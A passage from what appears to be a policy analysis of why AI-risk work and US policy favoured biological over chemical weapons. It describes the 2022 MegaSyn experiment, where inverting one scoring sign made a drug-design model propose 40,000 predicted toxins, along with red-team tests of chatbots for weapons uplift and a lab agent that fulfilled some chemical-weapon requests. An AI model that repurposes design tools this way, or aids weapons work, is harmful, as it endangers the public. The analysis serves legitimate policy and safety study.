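The chemical attack has twice the expected deaths, but the cut-off excludes it and would still exclude it if such an attack happened every month.

The ranking by expected deaths depends heavily on the estimated chance of the pandemic. If that chance were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a million, the pandemic's expected deaths would be 500 a year and it would rank first by either method. The two threats are equal at 1 in 500,000. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event precisely enough to say whether it is higher or lower than that, so putting chemical attacks first on expected deaths means relying on a very small number that could easily be wrong. The same uncertainty weakens the case for putting the pandemic first.

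A decision about AI also depends on how much AI changes each risk. Suppose a model raised the annual chance of the chemical attack from 20% to 30% and the annual chance of the pandemic from one in a million to two in a million. Each change would add 50 expected deaths a year, so a developer who wanted to prevent the most deaths would have equal reason to work on either.

Expected deaths leave out some reasons for preferring a cut-off. After a chemical attack, a society can work out what went wrong and tighten its laws, but it may not get a second chance after a catastrophe that destroys its institutions or kills everyone. The philosopher Toby Ord also counts the loss of all future generations, which makes extinction much worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone but allows a recovery. OpenAI has given a more modest reason for prioritising biological tests over chemical ones, which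 is that biological threats are potentially more severe.

The method's weakness is that its results depend heavily on the cut-off. A threshold of a thousand deaths would include Halabja and, on the American figure, Ghouta, but no chemical attack in history would meet a threshold of a million. A person can thus remove chemical weapons from the list by choosing a high threshold, without judging how likely chemical attacks are or whether AI makes them more likely.

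### What forecasters estimated

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) contains one of the most influential rankings of this kind. It estimates the chance that each of several risks will cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) in the next hundred years. Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 80 experts made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and then revised their answers. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median forecasts for the period to 2100, and the expert figures come from specialists in each risk.

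| Estimate | Nuclear war or weapons | Engineered pandemic or pathogen | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | 0.1% | About 3% | None given |
| Superforecasters: over 10% of people die | 4% | 0.8% | Not asked |
| Experts: over 10% of people die | 8% | 3% | Not asked |
| Superforecasters: extinction | 0.074% | 0.01% | Not asked |
| Experts: extinction | 0.55% | 1% | Not asked |

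Ord's table has no separate entry for chemical weapons, though it has general entries for other and unforeseen human-made risks. In the book, Ord does discuss Aum's sarin and VX attacks, but he uses them as evidence for worrying about biology. He describes the attacks as proof that some groups would act on a wish to end humanity, then asks what will happen once such a group can create a pandemic.

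Both sets of estimates predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the worst-case argument for biology was available before anyone had tested whether chatbots help people make weapons. Scale explains well why chemical weapons drew less attention. People who cared most about human extinction had little reason to study a weapon that had never killed a million people, and their forecasting exercises did not ask about it.

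The explanation from scale fits nuclear weapons poorly. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was five times as likely as one from an engineered pathogen, and the experts also put nuclear weapons well ahead. The experts ranked engineered pathogens higher only when asked about extinction, and the superforecasters did not do so even then. Ord's estimates put biological risk about 33 times higher than nuclear risk, so biology would still rank first if his biological estimate were three times too high and his nuclear estimate three times too low. A field that followed Ord would put biology first but would still have a reason to work on nuclear risk.

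These nuclear estimates mostly concern war between states, while tests of AI models assess whether a group or a new state could get a weapon. A single crude bomb would not cause a global famine, but the Hiroshima bomb killed at least 70,000 people, more than any chemical attack on record. A ranking by scale would therefore still put nuclear weapons above chemical ones, yet the WMDP benchmark covered chemistry and left nuclear weapons out.

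## The 2022 drug-discovery experiment

In March 2022, newspapers began reporting that AI could design chemical weapons. The reports described an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that uses AI to look for treatments for rare and neglected diseases. Its scientists had set their drug-design software to search for poisons instead of medicines and let it run overnight. The White House asked about the result within weeks. But the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which opened that June, had no question about chemical weapons, and AI safety never developed a lasting group working on them.

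### Reversing the model's aim

Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds the Convergence conference every two years. Scientists and disarmament specialists discuss what new research could mean for the chemical and biological weapons treaties. In 2021 the organisers invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to explain how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's team later wrote that they had never considered this before the invitation.

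*The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security* (Ekins, 2024) reproduces the e-mail that began the work. On 27 August 2021 Sean Ekins, who runs the company, asked a colleague, Fabio Urbina, for examples of misuse to show at the conference and suggested starting from the nerve agent VX. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that deals with unconventional weapons, was already funding a company research project on nerve agents and related pesticides. The staff therefore knew something about chemical weapons, but they had thought of toxicity as something to predict and avoid.

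The software, MegaSyn, combines two kinds of model. A generative model proposes new molecules, somewhat as a chatbot's model produces new sentences. Scoring models then predict how each molecule would behave in the body, including how toxic it would be. MegaSyn uses those scores to steer the next round of proposals, and over many rounds the generative model produces more molecules that score well. Only the scores determine which molecules the software favors, so anyone who changes the scoring can redirect the search.

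Normally, a molecule scores higher if it is likely to have the desired effect on the body and lower if it is likely to be toxic. For the experiment, the team rewarded toxicity as well and directed the search towards molecules like VX. Urbina told Chemistry World that within five minutes of discussing it, the team realised they basically had to flip one symbol in the code.

Urbina left the program running overnight. In under six hours it produced about 40,000 molecules that scored above the team's threshold. They included VX and several other known chemical weapons, although the team had not trained the software on these nerve agents. Some of the new molecules had a higher predicted toxicity than VX. The work required a 2015 Mac, some programming and public data, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Urbina and Ekins wondered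 whether they had already crossed an ethical line, and decided not to narrow down the list or test any of the molecules.

After the conference, the two wrote up the experiment with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, a social scientist who studies biological threats, and Cédric Invernizzi, an arms control specialist at Spiez. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their three-page commentary in March 2022. In a later talk, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recalled that Spiez approved the text before they submitted it, that they had censored it themselves, and that the editor and reviewers then cut more. Publication took five months, and the journal accidentally released the paper before telling its authors.

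### From a prediction to a weapon

The figure of 40,000 is a count of predictions. Nobody made any of the new molecules or measured their toxicity. The team also did not study whether a chemist could make them, whether they would stay stable in storage, whether anyone could produce them in quantity, or how an attacker would deliver them.

Some of the predictions must be wrong. Urbina told *Chemistry World* to expect false positives, but insisted that the list might well contain something more potent than VX. Errors are also more likely near the top of the list, because a program that keeps the highest-scoring molecules will keep both those that really are toxic and those whose toxicity the scoring model has overestimated. Connor Coley, who develops software of this kind at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), urged similar caution at a workshop in The Hague in June 2022. *Artificial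 Intelligence-Assisted Chemistry* (Saeed, Hotchkiss and colleagues, 2023) reports his view that the concern about misuse was obvious but "should not be overblown", and that users should always ask whether a model is working outside the range of cases where its predictions hold.

The rediscovery of VX is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because the team had directed the search toward compounds like it. Still, it suggests, as Urbina thought, that the scoring models had learned something real about this type of poison from other chemicals.

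*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational methods in cancer drug research, says the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design program and how much the redirected search yields, but did not show that any particular molecule was toxic. The review argues that the danger lies in the easy redirection, whether or not those molecules are toxic. That is a fair warning to drug designers, but judging the risk of chemical attacks also requires knowing whether a better list of molecules would help an attacker.

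Early commentators disagreed about this. Paul Rosenzweig, a lawyer and former Department of Homeland Security official, granted in *Artificial Intelligence and Chemical and Biological Weapons* (2022) that making such molecules is not trivial, but saw no reason why it should be less feasible for poisons than for medicines. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that those programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. Aum Shinrikyo's record supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view, since the sect had a trained chemist and a known nerve agent but did not cause the mass death its leader wanted.

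### The objection that known agents suffice

The fullest early criticism was *A different shade of grey*, an April 2022 blog post by the computational epidemiologist Chris von Csefalvay (2022). Von Csefalvay agreed that reversing the software was easy and called the paper an example of "trivial genius", since anyone who designs drugs by computer knows that a program for avoiding toxicity can also be used to seek it. But von Csefalvay disputed whether this brought anybody closer to an attack.

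Von Csefalvay argued that toxicity is only one of the things a weapon designer needs, and that a less poisonous agent may make a better weapon if it is easier to produce and handle. In this view, existing nerve agents are already lethal enough that a successor to VX would add little, and a known agent makes it easier for a government to deny responsibility. A few kinds of new agent could interest an attacker, but von Csefalvay did not think current models could help find them. The article therefore concluded that new rules would burden legitimate chemists and do little to stop a determined state.

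The attacks by Aum and those in Syria and Ukraine fit this argument, since none of them relied on a new agent. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist at the University of Tennessee who writes about scientific ethics, likewise told Chemistry World that he doubted even more toxic compounds would make a qualitative difference. But the objection concerns only new molecules, not whether AI could help someone make or use an existing one, which became the main question once chatbots could discuss chemistry.

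Marc-Michael Blum, a chemist who once ran the OPCW's laboratory, took a position between the two sides. His June 2022 reply in *Nature Machine Intelligence* was titled "No chemical killer AI (yet)". He returned to the subject in the chemical weapons chapter of *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025). He still thinks a group with few resources is unlikely to spend them on an untested molecule. He worries more about AI that reduces the knowledge a person needs by guiding them through the later stages of making and using a weapon.

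Blum also answers Vijay Pande, a biotechnology investor at Andreessen Horowitz, who had dismissed the experiment because it is "quite easy for molecules to be toxic". Blum replies that a chemical weapon needs both exceptionally high toxicity and suitable physical properties, and that states stockpiled fewer than ten agents in significant quantities during the Cold War. Designing an effective chemical weapon may therefore be as hard as designing an effective drug. This is a good answer to Pande, but it also makes the 40,000 molecules less alarming, since drug designers discard nearly all of their candidates.

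### The authors' later work

The authors' first published follow-up was a letter in July 2022, *A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022). "Dual use" describes research that can serve both good and harmful purposes. Ekins later explained what seemed new about the case by comparing it with five well-known examples of such research, on mousepox, polio, the 1918 influenza, H5N1 bird flu and horsepox, all of which required someone to make something in a laboratory. All five involved viruses, so even the person who had the idea for the chemical experiment turned to biology for precedents.

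Two longer papers followed in 2023. One made ten recommendations, including ethics training for computing students, keeping a human in the loop, limiting access to powerful tools through waiting lists or controlled interfaces, and asking researchers to disclose in their papers how others might misuse the work. The original commentary had criticized weak oversight of companies that make molecules to order. None of the ten recommendations mentions these companies, although they would be the nearest chemical equivalent of the firms that screen DNA orders.

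These papers do not refute the objection that known agents are enough for an attacker. The authors argued that scientists should think about misuse before it happens, which could be right even if this list of molecules was useless to an attacker. In August 2022, Ekins and Lentzos took the argument to governments. *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, a podcast episode by Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022), recorded their view that governments needed to work more actively on regulating machine-learning software.

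Their follow-up work also made the result look less like a way around the law. Ekins reports that all the compounds fall within a category already on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals. This seems to conflict with *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024), a policy brief from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI. The brief said that most of the new compounds and their key ingredients were on no government watch-list because they were new. It may have been right about names, since a list can cover a category without naming every molecule in it, but it gave the impression that existing controls did not reach these chemicals at all.

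On the closing slide of a later talk, Ekins noted that publication had increased engagement with dual use, and asked whether the experiment should "have even happened". He recommended weighing benefits against risks before starting such work.

### The press and the officials

The BBC, *The Economist*, the *Washington Post* and many others covered the experiment. Some coverage presented predictions as facts. Freethink's *From drugs to chemical weapons with a flip of an AI switch* stated that many of the compounds "were far more toxic" than known chemical weapons. Other outlets were more careful. A column in The Japan Times (2022) found the ease of the change alarming but thought it unlikely that anyone would soon use drug-discovery AI this way. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* responded "Well, maybe" to the claim that the molecules were likely deadly, and noted that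 the obstacles that keep AI from producing miracle drugs, such as stability and manufacturing, would hinder poisons too.

Several reports also confused chemical weapons with biological ones, although VX is a synthetic chemical and the experiment involved no living organisms. Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) was correct in its headline but used "bioweapons" in its first paragraph. Scientific American illustrated its article with a biohazard symbol and asked whether such software could lead to "an actual biological weapon". The researchers had encouraged the confusion by writing of "biochemical weapons", a phrase that King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) repeated in its title.

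Officials responded quickly. The table lists some of the contacts and invitations that Ekins has recorded.

| Date | Contact or invitation | The host's main concern |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | White House science office and National Security Council | Government policy |
| April 2022 | Seminar at Rutgers University | Ethics of reducing catastrophic biological risks |
| April 2022 | AI risk group at MIT | AI |
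| June 2022 | Australia Group, Paris | Export controls on chemical and biological goods |
| June 2022 | Workshop at the OPCW, The Hague | AI in chemistry |
| August 2022 | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Unconventional weapons |
| September 2022 | Spiez Convergence conference | Chemical and biological arms control |
| July 2024 | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Security of chemical facilities |

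The FBI also called, and in 2023 Ekins travelled to Brazil as part of a US State Department initiative. The experiment thus drew a good deal of government attention, mostly from people who already worked on chemical or biological weapons.

The workshop in The Hague shows how separate these people were from AI safety. Saeed and colleagues list 30 participants, one from Microsoft and the rest from universities, defence laboratories, the chemical industry, and the OPCW and its scientific advisory board. The list includes no AI safety organisation. The people best placed to judge the experiment discussed it with one another, at an organisation that already dealt only with chemical weapons.

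By the July 2024 CISA seminar, Ekins was also discussing language models. The slides describe a 2022 request from an unnamed organisation for help working out what risks a large model might pose and how to measure them. They also describe ChatGPT's chemistry as too generic to help a user much. The audience had limited power to act on any of this because Congress had let CISA's authority to regulate security at high-risk chemical plants expire a year earlier.

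### Why no lasting group formed within AI safety

It is hard to prove that no such studies exist, but people in the field noticed the gap. In January 2025 Blum wrote in Reinhold and colleagues that no public study had set out to assess the risks of AI for chemical weapons. Blum overlooked Meta's test of Llama 3, but a single trial that also covered biology does little to fill the gap. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, a paper on machine learning in chemistry, likewise finds that the vast majority of concern about dual use over two decades has focused on biology and advanced AI.

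Chemical risk drew less attention even though people in AI safety knew about the experiment. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for a movement that has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff, suggested it could be the field's "Sputnik moment". The Soviet satellite had shocked the United States into spending heavily on science, and the writer imagined a similar surge of money for AI safety research and regulation. The post drew two comments. One commenter, who works on simulations of materials, said that a list like this is the first stage of a search that usually leaves a handful of candidates. The commenter also could not see what military value a deadlier VX would add.

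Readers of LessWrong, a forum where much of the early debate about AI safety took place, discussed the experiment at greater length under a post titled *Dual use of artificial intelligence powered drug discovery*. The post presented the experiment as a real example of an old worry, that reversing the sign of an AI system's goal could turn "a 'friend' into an 'enemy'". Several commenters then debated whether AI developers would notice such an error. They were interested mainly in how AI systems acquire goals, and much less in the poison. One reader praised another's analysis of the chemistry but declined to vote for it, and suggested that its writer consider deleting it in case it helped someone make hazardous compounds. Such caution may have discouraged discussion of chemical weapons, although people who work on AI and biology built a field despite being cautious too.

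Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, also heard about the experiment early. Avin told Chemistry World that the drug-discovery community's shock was more surprising than the finding, and called for companies to routinely test their products for misuse, another lesson about AI development in general.

No source explains why these people did not go on to work on chemical weapons, so the reasons can only be inferred from careers, dates and citations. The authors' careers are the best documented. Ekins and Urbina had a drug company to run, Invernizzi worked for the Swiss government, and Lentzos studied biological threats. None of them belonged to an AI safety organisation that could have hired people to continue the work. By 2023 Ekins, Lentzos and Invernizzi were writing about AI that designs proteins, including an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*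 titled "There's a 'ChatGPT' for biology. What could go wrong?" Ekins and Urbina also contributed to a collection of views on the Biological Weapons Convention. When Reinhold and colleagues published their compendium in 2025, Lentzos wrote the chapter on biological weapons, not the one on chemical weapons.

This pattern supports the expert-community explanation. Biosecurity had organisations such as SecureBio that could develop tests for AI risks, while the chemical experiment's four authors had other jobs. It is unclear whether a grant or a supporting institution would have kept them working on chemical weapons, and they may have turned to proteins simply because new tools were appearing in that field.

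Timing probably mattered as well. The commentary came out eight months before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field expected AI companies to test their products for weapons risks. Once such testing became common, the companies wanted to know what a chatbot could tell a beginner, and an experiment by specialists with their own software did not test that. But timing explains little of the difference between chemistry and biology, because neither field had ChatGPT to study in March 2022. The 2022 request that Ekins describes, and the inclusion of chemistry in OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, also show that chemists had some involvement when attention moved to language models.

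The kind of model involved may also have discouraged AI safety researchers. They often concentrate on very large models from a few companies, which can add safeguards or delay a release. MegaSyn was a commercial product whose maker could restrict it, but similar software was freely available and the search needed only an old desktop computer, so there was no obvious company to persuade. This fits the tractability explanation, although many biological design tools are also open to everyone and have still attracted a good deal of concern.

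Writers on biology used the experiment more than people in AI safety who might have worked on chemistry. Kelsey Piper, reporting on it for Vox, moved from the chemical result to biology, where "some of the most exciting innovation" was happening, and gave a viral vaccine as an example of dual use. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, opened with the experiment and then discussed how to govern biosecurity threats. In November 2023 the National Academies' Forum on Microbial Threats hosted a webinar on AI and biosecurity, and the reading packet, *Charting a Responsible Future in AI and Biosecurity* (2023), included a presentation about the experiment.

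The Future of Life Institute's brief was an exception. Chaudhry and Klein's first recommendation was to test whether general-purpose models could help with chemical weapons. They also recommended DNA order screening and defences against disease outbreaks, but no similar measures for chemicals.

Jonas Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, gives the clearest reason for the move from chemical to biological risk. The article begins with the chemical experiment and turns to biology in the next sentence, arguing that biological agents can be transmissible and so may pose greater risks. Sandbrink was a doctoral researcher at Oxford funded by Open Philanthropy, so this argument about scale came from someone with close ties to AI safety's main funder. The article also distinguishes two effects of AI. Language models could give more people access to weapons that experts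 can already make, while biological design tools could increase the maximum harm experts could do.

Von Csefalvay's objection is strongest against design tools such as MegaSyn. Raising the limit on possible harm adds little in chemistry if sarin and VX are already as lethal as an attacker could want. It might add a great deal in biology, because a designed pathogen could in principle spread further and kill more people than any natural one. Sandbrink called such risks largely speculative in 2023, but they make the worst case for design tools far worse in biology than in chemistry. Other writers on biosecurity may have followed this reasoning when they used the experiment as an example, or they may have been writing about the subject they already knew.

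## How biology came first in United States policy from 2023

In spring 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a small black box onto the White House grounds for a briefing. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), it held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly. A chatbot had supplied the recipe. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) places the briefing in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing. White House staff had heard from Sean Ekins about AI and chemical weapons only a year earlier, but biology became the centre of American policy.

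### What Congress heard about biology

Casagrande chaired Gryphon Scientific, the biosecurity consultancy that later worked on benchmarks with OpenAI. In December 2023 he told a Senate forum how its work on AI had begun. According to *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023), Anthropic approached the firm, which had been working with AI developers since February. Staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of a biological attack. They put each question to the models at least ten times because a model's answers can vary.

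The models often made mistakes, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time. The team tested versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, and these did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that the same study would probably have found little risk a year earlier, and that models able to help an attacker might already be available a year later.

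Casagrande acknowledged that none of this measured uplift, but Gryphon had helped RAND with a small experiment that tried to. He reported that teams with a model did significantly better than teams with only the internet at planning the operational side of an attack, but not the scientific side. The results RAND published in January 2024 showed no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were.

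By then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already warned Congress. He told a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 that the company had spent six months studying biological misuse with biosecurity experts (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). He said its models could fill in some of the difficult steps in making a weapon, though "incompletely and unreliably", and extrapolated that they might fill in all of them in two or three years. Senators from both parties were alarmed (The Star, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, 2023).

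Amodei's testimony included no findings on non-biological weapons, only Anthropic's suspicion that similar misuse might be possible "in the cyber, chemical, and nuclear domains". He listed biology, cybersystems and radiological materials as risks that should have top priority in testing, but left out chemistry. Anthropic had hired biologists before it had any results, so it cannot have started with biology because of evidence that AI helped most there.

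Some politicians were interested in biology before either man spoke to them. Representative Anna Eshoo wrote to the White House about AI and biosecurity in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the week before Amodei testified, members of Congress introduced two bills on the security of made-to-order DNA.

### The chemical evidence from GPT-4

Evidence about chemical risk was available at the same time. In March 2023 OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4, which reported its safety tests of the model. More than 50 outside experts took part, and the tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 alone was not enough to let someone make such a weapon, but that it could make hard-to-find public information easier to get and understand.

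The most striking chemical test was in another section of the card, on connecting GPT-4 to other software. A tester gave the model access to scientific papers and to tools for finding molecules and checking whether suppliers sold them. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the system found an alternative compound that anyone could buy. OpenAI noted that the same method could find alternatives to dangerous compounds. Andrew White, a chemical engineer then at the University of Rochester, told the *Financial Times* that April that he had also used GPT-4 to suggest a possible new nerve agent.

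Another chemical warning came within weeks, when Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes of Carnegie Mellon University described a system that used GPT-4 to plan and run laboratory experiments. They asked it to make a set of illegal drugs and known chemical weapons, and it refused most, but not all, of the requests.

The biological evidence was better in one respect. Gryphon had repeated its questions thousands of times and could show that models were improving, while White's chemical demonstration was a single case with a harmless drug. But neither project had compared the model with ordinary tools, and White's had gone a step further in practice by finding something to buy. The difference in quality seems too small to explain why the biological risk was presented to the Senate as a national emergency while the chemical risk remained an example in a technical document.

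The people involved differed more. Casagrande ran a company that advised on biological threats, and an AI developer was paying for its advice. White was an academic who built AI tools for chemists. In late 2023 he helped to found FutureHouse, which later made biology benchmarks for AI models. Like the researchers who ran the 2022 drug-discovery experiment, he had no backing from an organisation dedicated to chemical weapons. The scale of a possible pandemic may also have helped Casagrande's case, because test tubes that could start one are more frightening to an official than a substitute for a cancer drug.

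### The executive order of October 2023

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023). It put biotechnology first among AI's most pressing security risks, ahead of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. But under its formal definition, a general-purpose model could qualify as dangerous if it substantially lowered the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.

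The section on weapons opened with the aim of reducing the risk that AI would be misused for CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". This focus affected what agencies and companies had to do.

| Part of the order | Biological | Chemical and nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a dangerous general-purpose model | Included | Included |
| Homeland Security study of AI and CBRN | Included | Included |
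| Energy Department tools for testing models | Included | Included |
| Weapons tests that companies had to report at first | Named | Not named |
| Lower computing threshold for reporting | For models trained mainly on biological sequences | None |
| Study by the National Academies | On AI and biosecurity | None |
| Screening of orders | For synthetic DNA and RNA | None |

Developers had to report to the government if training a model took more than a threshold number of calculations, or operations. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA or protein. Biological design models are much smaller than the models behind chatbots, so they would have fallen below the general threshold. The protein model ESM3, released in June 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, about a hundredth of the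 general threshold.

Chemical design models had no lower threshold, and any practical one would have missed software as small as that used in the 2022 experiment. The order did include chemistry in testing, telling the Energy Department to build tools to check whether models' outputs posed nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) tests models for nuclear knowledge in secret. But chemistry had nothing like the order's rules for DNA sellers, under which the White House science office was to write a screening framework, agencies were to tie research funding to it, and Homeland Security was to test whether screening worked.

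In an interview reported by AlterNet, Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI and now advises Anthropic, later cited the order's "long section on bio" as a sign of how alert the administration had been. *Politico* reported in December 2023 that RAND, a research organisation outside government, had played a key role in drafting the order, in a year when Open Philanthropy gave it more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's head, Jason Matheny, had served in the Biden White House and had raised similar concerns with the Senate in March. So the same few organisations produced the early evidence, briefed politicians and helped with the policy, much as the expert-community explanation predicts. This does not mean that their advice was wrong, or that officials would have ignored biology without it.

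### A chemical programme lapses

On the day Amodei testified, the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a programme dating from 2007. It required sites to report to the government if they held more than a set amount of any of some 300 chemicals. The government judged about 3,200 of these sites high-risk, and they had to write security plans and accept inspections. CISA, the federal agency that ran CFATS, also checked people with access to the chemicals against a terrorist watch list.

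Senator Rand Paul objected to passing the extension without a vote, and the Senate did not renew CISA's authority before it expired on 28 July 2023, three days after the testimony. Inspectors could no longer enforce security plans. Companies could still ask CISA for advice but did not have to follow it.

The lapse had nothing to do with AI. CFATS mainly protected large stocks from theft and sabotage, and would not have stopped someone from buying small quantities of an ingredient in a shop. But anyone who thought chatbots might help terrorists use chemicals had an obvious reason to want it restored. The executive order, signed three months later, created new controls on DNA orders but did not mention the lapsed controls on chemical plants. Only Congress could restore CISA's authority, so the omission may reflect the limits of an executive order more than a judgement about chemical risk.

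### Two advisory reports

Government bodies that dealt with several kinds of weapon treated chemical and biological risks more equally. In October 2022 the State Department asked its International Security Advisory Board, a group of outside experts, to study what AI would mean for arms control. Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* describes the board's 68-page report, which the department released in November 2023. The board warned that AI "is likely to lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons development", partly by reducing the research needed to find candidate weapons.

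The board was mostly hopeful about AI and nuclear weapons. It expected AI to detect subtle signs that a country was starting a weapons programme or diverting civilian work to military use, and urged the State Department to develop such methods with the intelligence agencies. This view of AI differed from the one Casagrande and Amodei had presented. Nuclear specialists already had a detection problem that AI might help to solve, so they could work on AI for years without considering what a terrorist might learn from a chatbot.

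The board gave biology more attention than chemistry when it turned to remedies. It recommended closer partnerships with biotechnology companies and work with allies to address the misuse of AI in biotechnology. The report also found no consensus within the government on how to approach the combination of AI and biotechnology.

In April 2024, the Department of Homeland Security finished the study that Biden's order required. Its office for countering weapons of mass destruction wrote the study after consulting government agencies, AI companies and academics. The study found that AI could lower barriers for attackers at every level of skill. It also warned that AI, combined with known limits in American rules on biological and chemical security, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely. By then CISA had lacked its chemical security powers for nine months. The department had its own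 chemical specialists, which may be why its study paid more attention to chemistry than the order's "particular focus" on biology required. But the most concrete measure that spring was again biological. Three days after the date on the study, the White House released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which set out how sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA should check their orders.

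### From repeal to the 2026 screening policy

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his administration remained interested in screening DNA orders. In May 2025 the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) told officials to revise or replace the screening framework within 90 days. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration's main statement of AI policy, had a separate section on biosecurity. According to News From The States, the plan warned that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". It proposed that federally funded institutions use only DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and that suppliers share information about suspicious customers. The plan also called for testing models for all CBRN and explosives risks but, like Biden's order, added a physical control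 only for biology.

Written policy still put biology first, but fewer people were left to carry it out. A biological security team had about 30 people by the end of Biden's term, but the new administration cut it until at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity, according to a *Washington Post* investigation summarised by The Jerusalem Post. The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank whose analysis The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites, found that biosecurity spending had peaked in 2024 and that the administration wanted further cuts.

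The replacement framework was also late. In June 2026, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator from Georgia, complained to the White House that more than 400 days had passed since the May 2025 order. Ossoff argued for DNA screening partly by citing the 2022 experiment on toxic molecules. But chemicals like VX aren't made from DNA, so the screening would not have stopped anyone from making them.

That same month, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) prints the text and the signatures. The other signatories include companies that make DNA and biosecurity researchers such as Jonas Sandbrink and the head of SecureBio. Richard Danzig, who had led the study of Aum Shinrikyo, and Christine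 Wormuth, who runs the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), also signed. The letter does not mention chemical or nuclear weapons.

The White House finally issued its new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers can lose up to five years of funding for a violation. Full enforcement begins in October 2027, but privately funded laboratories are exempt.

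The exemption is one reason biosecurity specialists still want a law. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but wanted screening for every customer. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that people can alter DNA without ordering it, and called for more spending on vaccines and hospitals. Both spoke to *Science*, and 王 (2026) summarised its report in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Bills in both chambers would extend screening to private buyers, but Congress had passed neither when the policy came out.

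The most prominent chemical measure of the period was aimed at drug trafficking, not AI. In December 2025, the White House order *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025) described illicit fentanyl as "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic".

### Did DNA orders make biology look more tractable?

Supporters of screening often say they back it because it is tractable. Josh Wentzel, of the think tank that helped to organise the 2026 letter, called the proposal "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial" in an interview for *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Ben Brooks, who signed the letter, described screening as "an important and tractable issue" in Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). Wormuth called it one of the most actionable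 steps available. People who disagreed about AI could also agree on screening. The letter's signatories concede that the evidence on present-day risk is "genuinely mixed" and argue that screening would be worthwhile whatever one thinks of AI. They include Sayash Kapoor, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about the technology.

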